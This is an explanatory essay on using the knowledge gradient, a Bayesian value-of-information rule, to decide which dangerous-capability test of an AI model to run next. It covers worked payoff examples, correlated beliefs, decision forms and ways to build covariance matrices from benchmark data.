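# Choosing the next AI evaluation with the knowledge gradient when beliefs are correlated

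## The problem of choosing the next evaluation

The knowledge gradient is a rule from operations research for deciding what to measure next when measurements are expensive and inexact. It scores each measurement by how much its result should improve the coming decision, on average, and selects the one with the highest score. Peter Frazier, Warren Powell and Savas Dayanik developed it in the late 2000s, and Powell's students and colleagues later used it in drug discovery, materials science and RNA research, as he recounts in *The Knowledge Gradient*. People who evaluate AI systems for dangerous capabilities face the same kind of choice.

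Suppose an evaluator has money and staff time for one more test of a new language model before the release decision, which is due soon. The evaluator doesn't yet know how well the model can carry out cyber operations, how long a task it can finish without human help, or how much AI research it can do. Each of these unknown quantities is an evaluation question, and θ_i denotes the i-th.

No test measures θ_i directly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes a dangerous capability evaluation as a measurement on proxy tasks, which should give strong evidence on whether a system is near a threshold that makes severe harm possible. Cost or ethics can rule out testing a dangerous task end to end, and nobody can run evaluations constantly. In AXRP's episode *34* (2024), Beth Barnes, the founder of the evaluation organisation METR, described the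 aim as starting from a threat model and building the measurement that gives as much information about it as possible.

Even a single question can be tested in several ways, at different costs. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) compares three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. HonestCyberEval costs little because it is self-contained and runs a simple loop. It is easier than a real attack because it points the model to the code that contains the planted flaw. A model that fails it is therefore unlikely to succeed in a real attack, but passing is only weak evidence that a model would succeed in one. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most vulnerabilities and appears to cost the most. An evaluator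 who can run only one more test has to compare these three with each other and with tests of autonomy and AI research.

### Beliefs, and what a result does to them

A prior is the evaluator's probability distribution over an unknown quantity before the test, for example a 20% chance that the model can break into a well-defended network. A posterior is the distribution after the result, perhaps 5% once the model has failed at an easier version of the task. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by reweighting each possible value of the quantity by how probable the observed result would be if that value were true.

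The usual prior for a quantity on a scale is a normal distribution, or bell curve. Its mean and variance determine it completely, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. An evaluator whose prior for cyber capability has a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10 thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the true level is between 40 and 60.

Covariance measures how much two uncertain quantities vary together. It is the expected product of their deviations from their means. Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so it always lies between −1 and 1. If cyber capability and autonomy each have a standard deviation of 10 and their covariance is 80, their correlation is 0.8.

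A joint prior covers all the questions. If it is normal, it consists of a list of means, μ, and a table, Σ, with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else. When the entries off the diagonal are not zero, the evaluator has correlated beliefs, and a result on one question changes the estimates for others. Suppose the autonomy and cyber scores both have a prior mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, with a correlation of 0.8. If an error-free test puts autonomy at 60, the cyber estimate rises to 58 and its standard deviation falls to 6, although nobody has run a cyber test. An autonomy result of 40 would have lowered the cyber estimate to 42 and reduced the uncertainty by the same amount. Real tests have measurement noise, with variance λ around the true value, which makes both the change in the estimate and the reduction in uncertainty smaller.

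*Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, a guide on Powell's website, describes alternatives as correlated in most applications. Independence makes the calculation particularly easy.

### What a test is worth

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the amount by which a signal, such as a measurement, could reduce the expected loss from a decision if the person making the decision used the signal optimally. When the result is still unknown, this value has to be averaged over the possible results, and the average is called the expected value of information.

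A small example with invented payoffs shows how this works. Releasing a safe model has a payoff of 10, releasing one that is dangerous in cyber operations has a payoff of −60, and holding the model back has a payoff of 0. With a 20% chance of danger, release has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so the evaluator should hold the model back and get 0. Now suppose the evaluator can first run a perfectly accurate cyber test. There is an 80% chance that the model passes and the evaluator releases it for a payoff of 10; otherwise, the evaluator holds it back for 0. The expected payoff with the test is 0.8 × 10 = 8, compared with 0 without it, so the test is worth 8.

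A more realistic cyber test is wrong one time in five, for safe and dangerous models alike. The model passes in 68% of cases, and the chance that it is dangerous is then about 6%, low enough to make release worthwhile. The value of the test drops to 4.

The knowledge gradient (KG) is this same quantity for one more measurement x:

KG(x) = E[value of the best decision after test x] − value of the best decision now

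The E stands for the average over the test's possible results, weighted by their probabilities under the current beliefs. The evaluator computes the difference for every available test and runs the test for which it is largest. The difference can never be negative, since an evaluator who uses results correctly can ignore a useless one. The rule is myopic, meaning it treats each test as if it were the last. If there is money for another round, the evaluator updates the beliefs and repeats the calculation.

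The knowledge gradient assigns zero value to a test that cannot change the decision, however much the evaluator would learn from it. This differs from a rule that targets the largest uncertainty, and it is mostly an advantage for a release decision. But it can also leave the evaluator without guidance. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) discusses the case in which every result is a yes or no. One such result can change an estimate only by a limited amount, so all the available measurements may score zero while the right choice is still far from certain. The evaluator then needs a fallback, such as choosing at random. With normally distributed results, there is always a small chance of a result surprising enough to change the decision, so the scores are not all zero, though they can be tiny.

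The formula also depends on who makes the decision. Evaluators often hand their results to a company board or a regulator, who may be more cautious than the evaluator's payoffs imply. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) therefore replaces the ideal decision in the formula with the one the other party would actually make. In its experiments, a decision maker either deploys one of several candidates or keeps a default, and a single parameter sets how cautious the decision maker is. The experiments compare two versions of the knowledge gradient that differ only in which decision they use, so any difference in their results comes from the decision maker's rule.

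Mougan and colleagues doubt that one metric can capture the informational value of an evaluation, because one test may be better on some dimensions of a risk and worse on others. The knowledge gradient does produce a single number, but somebody must first write down the decision and say how bad each mistake would be. The method therefore still requires the normative judgment that Mougan and colleagues want from regulators, but makes it explicit in the payoffs, where others can see and dispute it.

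### How correlation can change the order

We can add a second test to the example, an error-free test of autonomy. The evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the model can sustain long autonomous tasks. The decision is still only about cyber risk.

If the evaluator regards the two capabilities as unrelated, the autonomy test has no value for this decision, because whatever the result, the chance of cyber danger stays at 20% and the evaluator still holds the model back. The flawed cyber test is worth 4, so it is the better choice.

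Suppose instead that the evaluator expects the capabilities to occur together and gives an 18% chance to the model having both, where independence would imply 6%. The autonomy test has a 70% chance of finding no such capability. That result now cuts the chance of cyber danger to about 3%, which makes release worth 8. If the test does find the capability, the chance of cyber danger rises to 60% and the evaluator withholds the model. The autonomy test is therefore worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, more than the direct cyber test, even though the decision depends only on cyber risk. All of this value is spillover, the part of a test's value that comes from changed beliefs about questions it did not measure.

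Correlation changes the choice of test only if it is strong enough. Here it is about 0.65, but below roughly 0.53 the cyber test would rank first again. Below roughly 0.22 the autonomy test would have no value, because even a reassuring result would leave the chance of danger above one in seven, the highest chance at which release is worthwhile.

The same arithmetic shows that the test can do harm if the evaluator's assumption is wrong. If the capabilities are actually unrelated, an evaluator who relies on the 18% figure will release the model after a reassuring autonomy result, believing that the chance of danger is 3% when it is still 20%. Averaged over both possible results, the test then leads to an expected loss of 2.8 instead of the gain of 5.6 that the evaluator expected.

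### Correlated beliefs and correlated noise

Two sets of scores can also move together because the tests share a source of error. If one automated grader marks both the cyber test and the autonomy test too leniently, both scores come out too high, even if the capabilities are unrelated. This is correlated noise, which concerns the gaps between the scores and the true levels θ_i, whereas correlated beliefs concern the levels themselves.

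In their 2009 paper, Frazier, Powell and Dayanik use a prior that allows any pattern of correlation among the true values, but they assume that the errors of separate measurements are independent. Simulation researchers sometimes create correlated errors on purpose by running every alternative on the same random inputs, so that the shared error cancels when they compare two alternatives.

Confusing correlated beliefs with correlated errors can push an estimate in the wrong direction. If beliefs about the two capabilities are positively correlated, a high autonomy score is a reason to raise the cyber estimate. If only the errors are correlated, an autonomy score by itself is no reason to change the cyber estimate. Once there is also a cyber score, a high autonomy score is a reason to *lower* the cyber estimate, because it makes a lenient grader more likely. An evaluator who knows only that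 past models' scores rose and fell together cannot tell how much of the pattern comes from the capabilities and how much from the tests.

### Where the rule comes from

The idea of looking one measurement ahead is older than the name "knowledge gradient". Jonas Mockus used it in 1972 to search for the extreme value of an unknown function, with a prior for functions of a single variable. Statisticians came to it through ranking and selection, the problem of finding the best of several alternatives from noisy samples. Gupta and Miescke studied how to select the largest of several normal means in *Bayesian look ahead one stage sampling allocations* (1994). They continued this work in *Bayesian look ahead one-stage sampling allocations for selection of the best population* (1996), for independent normal populations with unknown means and a common, known variance.

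*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) traces the knowledge gradient to this one-step policy. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik named the method and developed its theory in 2008, in *A Knowledge-Gradient Policy for Sequential Information Collection*, which still assumed independent beliefs about the alternatives. Their 2009 paper, *The Knowledge-Gradient Policy for Correlated Normal Beliefs*, extended the method to a general multivariate normal prior. The 2009 paper won a Test of Time award in 2025 from INFORMS, the American society for operations research.

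Powell thinks the 2009 version of the knowledge gradient was the first policy to capture correlations between beliefs about different alternatives explicitly. That seems right for lists of separate alternatives but too strong in general, since a prior over functions like the one Mockus used already links neighbouring points. The 2009 version lets an evaluator set the covariance of each pair of alternatives separately, provided the whole table is consistent. This is useful for alternatives such as cyber capability and AI research skill, which do not lie along a line.

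Powell also contrasts the knowledge gradient with upper confidence bounds, a popular family of rules that add an uncertainty bonus to each alternative's current estimate. These rules are easy to compute, but the user has to tune the size of the bonus. In his experience, the knowledge gradient suits problems where experiments are expensive and choices must rely heavily on prior knowledge. He supervised much of the research, so he is not a neutral judge, but his description fits AI evaluation. According to *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026), the knowledge gradient is still widely used in Bayesian optimisation, the search for the best input to a function that is expensive to evaluate.

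### Use in AI risk evaluation so far

Five searches of the preprint server arXiv and one general web search, up to October 2026, found no published use of the knowledge gradient to allocate effort among AI risk evaluations. These searches would miss unpublished work inside laboratories and government institutes.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that risk assessment effort should go to the experiments with the most value of information. They suggest finding these through sensitivity analysis, which shows which parameters' uncertainty most affects the upper bound of the estimated risk, or by looking for the most influential disagreements among experts. Either method could rank a parameter first even if no plausible value of it would change what a company or regulator does. The knowledge gradient would give a test of that parameter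 a score of zero. The paper's risk models also leave out some dependencies. The researchers expect an attack's chance of success and the number of people who attempt it to rise together, but they do not yet measure this covariance.

Work on neighbouring problems comes closer. *A Sequential Optimal Learning Approach to Automated Prompt Engineering* (2025) uses the knowledge gradient to choose which prompt to try next on a language model. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) divides a fixed number of trials among test scenarios for an AI agent, but it uses Thompson sampling, which draws a random value from each scenario's posterior and picks the scenario with the best draw. It aims to find as many serious failures as possible, so a failure counts even if it would not change anyone's decision about the agent.

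## State the decision the evaluations will inform

A joint prior gives the probability of every combination of capabilities. To compute the knowledge gradient, we also need a list of actions and a measure of how good or bad their outcomes would be, because the calculation compares the best decision before a test with the best decision after it.

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) draw similar advice from their work designing safety evaluations at the company Pattern Labs. They recommend identifying who will use the results, and for which decision, before building any test. In their running example, a decision maker must decide whether to allow deployment of an AI system that could help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The decision maker cares only about the coming year, one jurisdiction and developers who already work at the infrastructure.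 These details change which tests are useful. An insider already knows the target, so the system's skill at researching it from outside matters much less than its ability to help an attacker move from one computer to another inside the network.

The payoffs must cover both ways of getting such a decision wrong. Missing a dangerous capability exposes people to harm. An evaluation that is too strict needlessly holds back a useful system, and Gekker and colleagues add that it can make evaluators lose the trust they need when a real danger appears. Only differences between payoffs affect the choice, so the evaluator can set the payoff of one action to 0 and measure the others relative to it.

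### Three forms of decision

In ranking and selection, the decision is to choose the best alternative. For example, a developer may have several candidate safeguards against cyber misuse and enough staff to maintain only one. If it picks safeguard i, it receives the net benefit θ_i. Before any further test, the best decision has an expected net benefit equal to the largest of the means μ_i.

A developer may instead attach a separate safeguard to each question, for example restricting access to cyber tools if cyber capability is too high and limiting unsupervised running time if autonomy is too high. If we measure θ_i in units of payoff from the point at which safeguard i becomes worthwhile, imposing the safeguard has a payoff of θ_i and leaving it off has a payoff of 0. A negative θ_i means that the safeguard's drawbacks would outweigh the harm it prevents. The best set of decisions is worth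 Σ_i max(μ_i, 0).

This resembles the portfolio problem in *The value of information in portfolio problems with dependent projects* (Bhattacharjya, Eidsvik and Mukerji, 2012), where a decision maker selects a subset of candidate projects. *Sequential Bayes-Optimal Policies for Multiple Comparisons with a Known Standard* (Xie and Frazier, 2013) studies the closely related problem of determining by simulation which of several systems perform above a known threshold. Xie and Frazier's poster *Sequential Bayes-Optimal Policies for Multiple Comparisons with a Control* applies the method to 625 combinations of ambulance plan and call rate, where a plan has to answer 70% of calls on time. The reward is the number of combinations classified correctly, so misjudging a plan that reaches 69% lowers it as much as misjudging one that reaches 30%. This reward suits dangerous capabilities poorly, since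 a model far above the threshold can presumably do much more damage than one just above it. A payoff of θ_i takes the distance from the threshold into account.

The last form is a single release decision that depends on all the questions together. Holding the model back has a payoff of w_1θ_1 + w_2θ_2 + …, and releasing it has a payoff of 0. Each weight is how much that capability contributes to the overall harm. *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2017) gives the example of an investor who can examine each company in a conglomerate separately but has to buy the whole conglomerate or none of it.

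### Direct value and spillover

For separate safeguards with normal beliefs, the new estimate for question i after test x is μ_i + σ̃_i(x)Z. Here Z is a standard normal variable shared by all questions, and σ̃_i(x) is how far the estimate for question i moves when the test result is one standard deviation from its forecast.

Suppose μ_i is negative, so the evaluator would currently leave safeguard i off. The test improves this decision only if its result lifts the estimate above zero. Because Z is symmetric, the sign of σ̃_i(x) makes no difference to the average, and we can write s for |σ̃_i(x)|. The gain is sZ − |μ_i| when Z is greater than |μ_i|/s, and otherwise it is zero. Averaging over Z gives

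E[gain on question i] = sφ(|μ_i|/s) − |μ_i|Φ(−|μ_i|/s) = s f(−|μ_i|/s), where f(z) = φ(z) + zΦ(z)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the probability to the left of a point. If μ_i is positive, the evaluator would currently impose the safeguard and gains only when the result pushes the estimate below zero. By symmetry the average gain is the same. The payoffs of separate safeguards add up, so the gains do too:

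KG(x) = Σ_i |σ̃_i(x)| f(−|μ_i|/|σ̃_i(x)|)

A question contributes zero if the test cannot change its estimate. The term for the tested question, i = x, is the test's direct value, and the sum of the other terms is its spillover.

The function f falls quickly as the estimate gets further from the threshold, from 0.399 at z = 0 to 0.083 at z = −1 and 0.008 at z = −2. A question therefore adds much to the knowledge gradient only if the test can plausibly move the estimate for that question across the threshold.

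Suppose the autonomy estimate is 2 and the cyber estimate is 0, both with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. An autonomy test with noise variance 0.25 has a direct value of 0.004, because the evaluator is already nearly certain to impose the autonomy safeguard. Its spillover value for the cyber decision is 0.285, because that decision is evenly balanced and the autonomy result moves the cyber estimate. A cyber test with the same noise is worth more, about 0.357. But if the cyber test's noise variance is higher than about 0.9, the autonomy test ranks first, almost entirely because of its spillover.

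The sum is correct only if the safeguards are separate. If one team has time to implement only one of them, or if restricting access makes the limit on running time redundant, the evaluator has to compare combinations of safeguards, and the knowledge gradient no longer splits into one term per question.

### The same test under different decisions

The form of the decision can matter more than the correlation. For example, two questions might each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a test whose noise variance is 0.25. A result one standard deviation above its forecast then raises the estimate for the tested question by 1/√1.25 = 0.894 and changes the other estimate by 0.894ρ, where ρ is the correlation. The knowledge gradient is 0.357 × (1 − ρ) for choosing the better of two safeguards, 0.357 × (1 + |ρ|) for two separate safeguard decisions, and 0.357 × (1 + ρ) for one release decision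 that gives each question a weight of 1.

| Correlation | Choose the better of two | Two separate safeguard decisions | One release decision on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.642 | 0.642 | 0.071 |
| 0 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| 0.8 | 0.071 | 0.642 | 0.642 |

With no correlation, the test has the same value for all three decisions. At a correlation of 0.8, it is worth nine times as much for the release decision as for the choice between two safeguards, although the beliefs, the test and its noise are the same for both decisions.

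When a developer has to pick one of two safeguards, only the difference between them matters. Liang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a voter's payoff depends on the gap in quality between two candidates. With a correlation of 0.8, a good result for the first safeguard raises its estimate by 0.894 and the second's by 0.716. The gap changes by only 0.179, so the developer learns little about which one to choose.

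Less is also at stake in that choice, because two safeguards with strongly correlated benefits are probably about equally good, and picking the worse one loses little benefit. Even error-free tests of both would be worth only 0.252, compared with 0.564 if the safeguards were uncorrelated. For the release decision, positive correlation makes testing more valuable, because a high cyber result also raises the autonomy estimate, and both increases raise the sum. With a negative correlation, the two changes nearly cancel. When each safeguard is decided on separately, the sign of the correlation doesn't matter, because a result that lowers the second estimate is as useful for the second decision as one that raises it.

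The value of a test also depends on the means, and it can be lower for an evaluator who can set each safeguard separately than for one who makes a single choice for the whole model. Suppose the means are 2 and −2 and the correlation is 0.8. An evaluator who sets the safeguards separately will almost certainly impose the first and leave off the second whatever the test shows, so the test is worth less than 0.005. If there is only one release decision, the two means cancel, the decision is evenly balanced and the same test is worth 0.642. *The Value of Information Given Decision Flexibility* uses a simple economic example to explore how the freedom to act affects the value of information. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, asks more generally which changes to a decision problem make information more valuable.

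### When variance reduction gives the same ranking

Several systems for evaluating language models use a simpler rule, variance reduction, which chooses the test that most reduces uncertainty about a stated quantity. It ranks tests in the same order as the knowledge gradient if there is a single release decision with two actions, the payoffs are linear in θ, the tests have equal cost, and the stated quantity is the weighted sum in the payoff.

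To see why, call the weighted sum S and its current mean m. Let s_x be the distance that the mean of S moves when the result of test x is one standard deviation from its forecast, which is |Σ_i w_i σ̃_i(x)|. The release decision is a threshold decision about the single quantity S, so the argument for one safeguard applies again:

KG(x) = s_x f(−|m|/s_x) = s_x φ(m/s_x) − |m| Φ(−|m|/s_x)

The derivative of this expression with respect to s_x is φ(m/s_x), which is always positive. The mean m is the same for every test, so a test with a larger s_x always has a larger knowledge gradient.

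With normal beliefs, the variance of S after test x is its current variance minus s_x². Ranking the tests from largest to smallest s_x therefore gives the same order as ranking them from least to most remaining variance. A constant in the payoffs, such as a fixed cost of delaying the release, changes m but not the ranking.

The result also holds for nonlinear payoffs. Liang and colleagues point out that when the payoff depends on one unknown quantity, S, and the signals are normal, the signal that leaves S with the lowest variance is best for any payoff function. Each such signal is equivalent to a reading of S with independent error. Adding random noise to the more accurate of two readings would reproduce the less accurate one, so the less accurate reading can never lead to better decisions.

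So the equivalence still holds with several thresholds if they all apply to the same sum, S. For example, a developer might release a model fully at a low S, give access only to vetted customers at a middling S, and withhold it at a high S. The equivalence also holds if harm grows faster and faster as S rises. In these cases, the formula with f no longer gives the size of the knowledge gradient, but the ranking of the tests stays the same.

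The equivalence fails when more than one quantity affects the payoff. The clearest example is a decision about separate safeguards for autonomy and cyber capabilities. Suppose the autonomy and cyber estimates are 2 and 0, each with variance 1, and are uncorrelated. Testing either one with noise variance 0.25 reduces the total variance by 0.8, so variance reduction ranks the tests equally. However, the knowledge gradient is 0.004 for the autonomy test and 0.357 for the cyber test. The equivalence also fails when choosing among three or more alternatives, because there is more than one difference between them to learn about. It fails again when harm requires two capabilities at once, such as an attack that needs both cyber skill and long unsupervised operation, because no weighted sum of the capabilities can represent that harm.

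Liang and colleagues identify an exception for prediction. If the evaluator must publish an estimate for every question, and the payoff falls as the squared errors grow, then minimising a weighted sum of variances is the right rule for any number of questions. An institute that publishes capability estimates for others to use might reasonably see its job this way.

Costs also matter. The two rules rank the tests in the same order but disagree on how much better one test is than another, so they can choose different tests after dividing by cost. Suppose the mean of S is one unit from the threshold. One test would reduce the variance by 1 and costs 6, and another would reduce it by 0.25 and costs 1. The second test removes more variance per unit of cost. But the first has a knowledge gradient of 0.083, against 0.004 for the second, and is still about three times better after dividing by cost.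 The smaller reduction in variance is nearly worthless here because it will rarely move the estimate far enough to change the decision.

The proof also requires beliefs and test errors to be normally distributed. Liang and colleagues say they rely on normality most heavily for their claim to cover all payoff functions. A test that gives only a pass or a fail does not have normally distributed errors.

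### Payoffs when people dispute the harms

Company staff, regulators and outside critics are unlikely to agree on how bad a cyberattack would be compared with a delayed release, but they often don't need to in order to choose the next test. Multiplying every payoff by the same number multiplies every knowledge gradient by that number, so the ranking of the tests stays the same. For a single release decision with normal beliefs and equal costs, the threshold doesn't affect the ranking either, so the parties only have to agree on the weights.

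It helps to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Whether a model with a given level of cyber skill would help criminals is a factual question, so the evaluator can treat the answer as another uncertain quantity in the joint prior. How many months of delayed benefits are acceptable to prevent one serious attack is a value judgment, which belongs in the payoffs.

The evaluator can then rank the tests under each party's payoffs. If the same test comes first every time, the dispute doesn't affect the choice of test this round. If not, it helps to find the ratio of harms at which the ranking changes, since people may be able to say whether they would put the ratio above or below that value without agreeing on a precise figure.

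Suppose cyber capability and autonomy have separate safeguards, and each capability estimate is at its threshold with a variance of 1. The noise variance is 1 for the cyber test and 0.25 for the autonomy test. If the two estimates are uncorrelated, the cyber test ranks first when the stakes in the cyber decision are more than 1.26 times those in the autonomy decision. At a correlation of 0.5, the ratio has to exceed 2.08. At 0.8, the autonomy test ranks first however much more the cyber decision matters, because its lower noise lets it move the cyber estimate slightly further, on average, than the cyber test does. A dispute about harms then doesn't affect the choice of test, but the choice depends much more on the assumed correlation.

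When the order depends on the payoffs, no calculation can determine whose payoffs are right. The evaluator should at least state which harms and costs the calculation counts. The evaluator could average the parties' payoffs, but that requires a common scale and a weight for each party, which may be as controversial as the original question.

### What a published capability threshold supplies

A capability threshold is the level at which a capability becomes dangerous enough to make a threat more likely. It can be a test score, a number of vulnerabilities found from a list or a comparison with human skill. Gekker and colleagues describe two ways to set a threshold. One is to find the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable, and the other is to ask what would exceed the tools attackers already have. For their infrastructure example, they suggest a threshold of being able to write code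 that moves through the network and causes damage 10% of the time.

They want thresholds to be reasonably convenient to measure, closely tied to the threat and easy to resolve, meaning that experts who see the results should agree on whether the model has crossed the threshold. They would rather argue about this while designing the evaluation than after the results arrive. They therefore prefer to rely mainly on capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds.

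Such a threshold is a good start for the knowledge gradient because it identifies a question and a point from which to measure θ_i. A developer's policy may also specify the safeguard that applies above that point. But the threshold doesn't show how quickly the harm grows above it or how much is lost by applying the safeguard below it. Two developers could publish the same threshold and disagree about both, and their knowledge gradients would then differ. A list of thresholds also lacks weights for comparing one capability with another. If the decision is whether to release the model at all, somebody still has to explain how to combine a result just below the cyber threshold with one just below the autonomy threshold.

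A threshold also doesn't specify how sure the developer must be that the model has crossed it. Suppose that leaving a safeguard off causes a loss of six for each unit by which the model exceeds the threshold, while imposing it causes a loss of one for each unit by which the model falls short. With a normal posterior, the developer should impose the safeguard once the estimate is within about 0.7 standard deviations below the threshold. A developer who waits for the estimate to reach the threshold acts as if the two kinds of mistake were equally bad. If the developer has committed to waiting anyway, the evaluator should use that rule in its calculations, as it would use the rule of any other outside decision maker.

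## Build a joint prior over the questions

Once the payoffs are fixed, the evaluator needs the means μ and the covariance matrix Σ. The means are ordinary forecasts, one for each question. The covariance matrix is harder to specify because it grows quickly with the number of questions. For 20 questions it has 20 variances and 190 covariances, and nobody has well-founded opinions about that many relationships between AI capabilities. Practical methods, including the language model evaluation systems ACE, ProEval and BayesAME, therefore derive the matrix from far fewer assumptions.

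The evaluator also has to choose a scale. Test scores must lie between 0% and 100%, but a normal distribution has no limits, so a common choice is to model the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% is 0.41 and a rise from 90% to 95% is 0.75, which fits the intuition that the last few points are harder to gain.

### Four ways to construct the matrix

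A hierarchical prior splits each unknown quantity into parts that it shares with other questions and a part of its own:

θ_i = μ_i + g + d_k(i) + q_i

Here g is the model's general level, d_k(i) is its extra strength or weakness in question i's domain k, and q_i is specific to question i. The three parts are independent and have a mean of zero. Suppose their variances are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so each θ_i has a variance of 1. Two questions in the same domain share g and d, so their covariance is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, while questions in different domains share only g and have a covariance of 0.5. These covariances are also the correlations because every θ_i has a variance of 1.

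The same three numbers limit how much the evaluator can learn from indirect tests. Tests in other domains can at best reveal g, so half of the variance remains no matter how many the evaluator runs. Tests of other questions in the same domain can at best reveal g and d together, which leaves a fifth of the variance that only a direct test can reduce.

This prior needs just three variances and a list of domains, but it treats every pair of domains alike. An evaluator who thinks cyber capability is closer to AI research than to biology needs something more flexible, such as a factor model:

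θ = μ + Λf + ε, so Σ = ΛΛ' + Ψ

The vector f contains a few independent factors, each with variance 1. The matrix Λ contains the loadings, which determine how strongly each question depends on each factor. Ψ is a diagonal matrix of question-specific variances. The hierarchical prior is a special case in which every question has a loading of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 on a general factor and √0.3 ≈ 0.55 on the factor for its own domain.

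Loadings can also be negative, which is useful when developers trade one skill for another. Suppose coding and mathematics both have a loading of 0.8 on the general factor, but a second factor has a loading of 0.4 for coding and −0.4 for mathematics. The general factor alone would give them a covariance of 0.64, and the second factor reduces it by 0.16 to 0.48.

The evaluator can also fill in the loadings from known features of the questions, such as whether the tasks require long planning or specialist knowledge. *The Knowledge Gradient Policy Using A Sparse Additive Belief Model* (Li, Liu and Powell, 2014) describes the general form of this idea. If X lists the features of each alternative and the values are Xα, then a normal belief about the coefficients α with covariance C implies a covariance of XCX' for the values. The evaluator then updates beliefs about a few coefficients instead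 of the whole matrix. For AI evaluation, adding Ψ is wise here too, because otherwise any two questions with the same features would need to have the same answer.

For tests in which each item is passed or failed, the counterpart of a factor model is multidimensional item response theory, in which several underlying abilities determine the chance of success on each item. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that any reading of a score as capability assumes some theory of this kind, and that evaluators should state theirs. Some of the alternatives they describe don't reduce to a covariance matrix. For example, if a task requires every skill on a list, better planning helps a model only if it already has the other skills. The strength of the relationship between planning and success then depends on the level of capability, and a single correlation can only average across those levels.

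The third construction is a Gaussian process, in which the covariance depends on how similar the questions are:

Σ_ij = s² exp(−d_ij² / 2ℓ²)

Here d_ij is the distance between the descriptions of capabilities i and j, and the length scale ℓ determines how fast the correlation falls as the distance grows. At a distance of ℓ the correlation is 0.61, and at twice that distance it is 0.14. The evaluator can compute the distances with an embedding model, which turns each description into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together.

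In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on individual prompts. They used embeddings to group similar prompts and assumed that a model has the same success rate on every prompt in a group. On four sets of adversarial prompts, run on two small language models, this reduced the average prediction error by 4% to 73%. Treating all the prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Earlier, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) used task labels to form the groups instead.

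This is good evidence that similar prompts produce similar results within a benchmark, but weaker support for using text similarity between whole capabilities. "Writes working exploits" and "refuses to write exploits" have similar wording but describe very different quantities. An evaluator should therefore fit the length scale to earlier models' scores where possible. Adding a constant to every entry of the matrix, to represent general capability, also helps. Without it, the correlation between distant questions would be close to zero, which the data on existing models clearly contradict.

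Finally, the evaluator can estimate the matrix directly from earlier models. If y_m is the list of scores for model m, ȳ is the average list and there are N models, the sample covariance is

S = Σ_m (y_m − ȳ)(y_m − ȳ)' / (N − 1)

where Σ_m means a sum over the models. With ten models and 20 questions, at least 11 independent weighted combinations of the questions have a sample variance of exactly zero. An evaluator who used S as a prior would be certain about all of them before running any test. The individual correlations are imprecise too. A sample correlation of 0.8 from ten independent models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.34 to 0.95, and real models are not independent, because many share a developer or training data.

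Shrinkage reduces both problems by mixing the sample covariance with a simpler target T, such as the hierarchical prior:

Σ = (1 − α)S + αT

The weight α on the target should be larger when there are fewer models. If the sample correlation is 0.95, the target correlation is 0.5 and α is 0.6, the combined correlation is 0.68 for questions with equal variances. To choose α, the evaluator can leave out one model at a time and see which value best predicts the omitted model's scores from the other models' scores. S also includes test noise, which the evaluator must subtract to get the covariance of the capabilities.

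### How strongly AI capabilities are correlated

The research organisation Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks, chosen so that each pair shared at least five models. It used rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If we treat these figures as ordinary correlations, they correspond to a hierarchical prior with variances of about 0.68 for the general level, 0.11 for the domain and 0.21 for the question. Domains would then matter much less than in the example above.

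Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and described each model by a single number. They fitted

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, α_b is the slope for that benchmark and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The data were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the average R², the share of the variation in scores that the fit explains, was 0.71. For those with more than 40 scores it was 0.81. An evaluator can use this as a ready-made factor model. On the log-odds scale, the covariance between benchmarks a and b is α_a α_b Var(C), and the errors of the fit show how large Ψ should be.

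The errors are partly systematic. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues regard this as weak evidence that the developers have different priorities.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the same pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variance. The first component explains about half the variance, and its largest weights are all positive. The second is only borderline significant compared with random data. Models score high on it if they are good at agentic tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude.

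The analysis offers two explanations for the large first component. There may be one underlying ability that improves everything at once, or developers may pay separately for progress in many unrelated skills because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both cases. Epoch AI thinks the second component is weak evidence for separate skills.

If the correlations among ordinary benchmarks come from one underlying ability, they should extend to dangerous skills that no developer trained for, such as planning an attack on a power grid. They may not extend that far if they come from commercial priorities, because nobody wants to sell those skills. The benchmark correlations above can't show which explanation is right, so an evaluator should be less confident about correlations that involve dangerous capabilities than about those between coding and mathematics.

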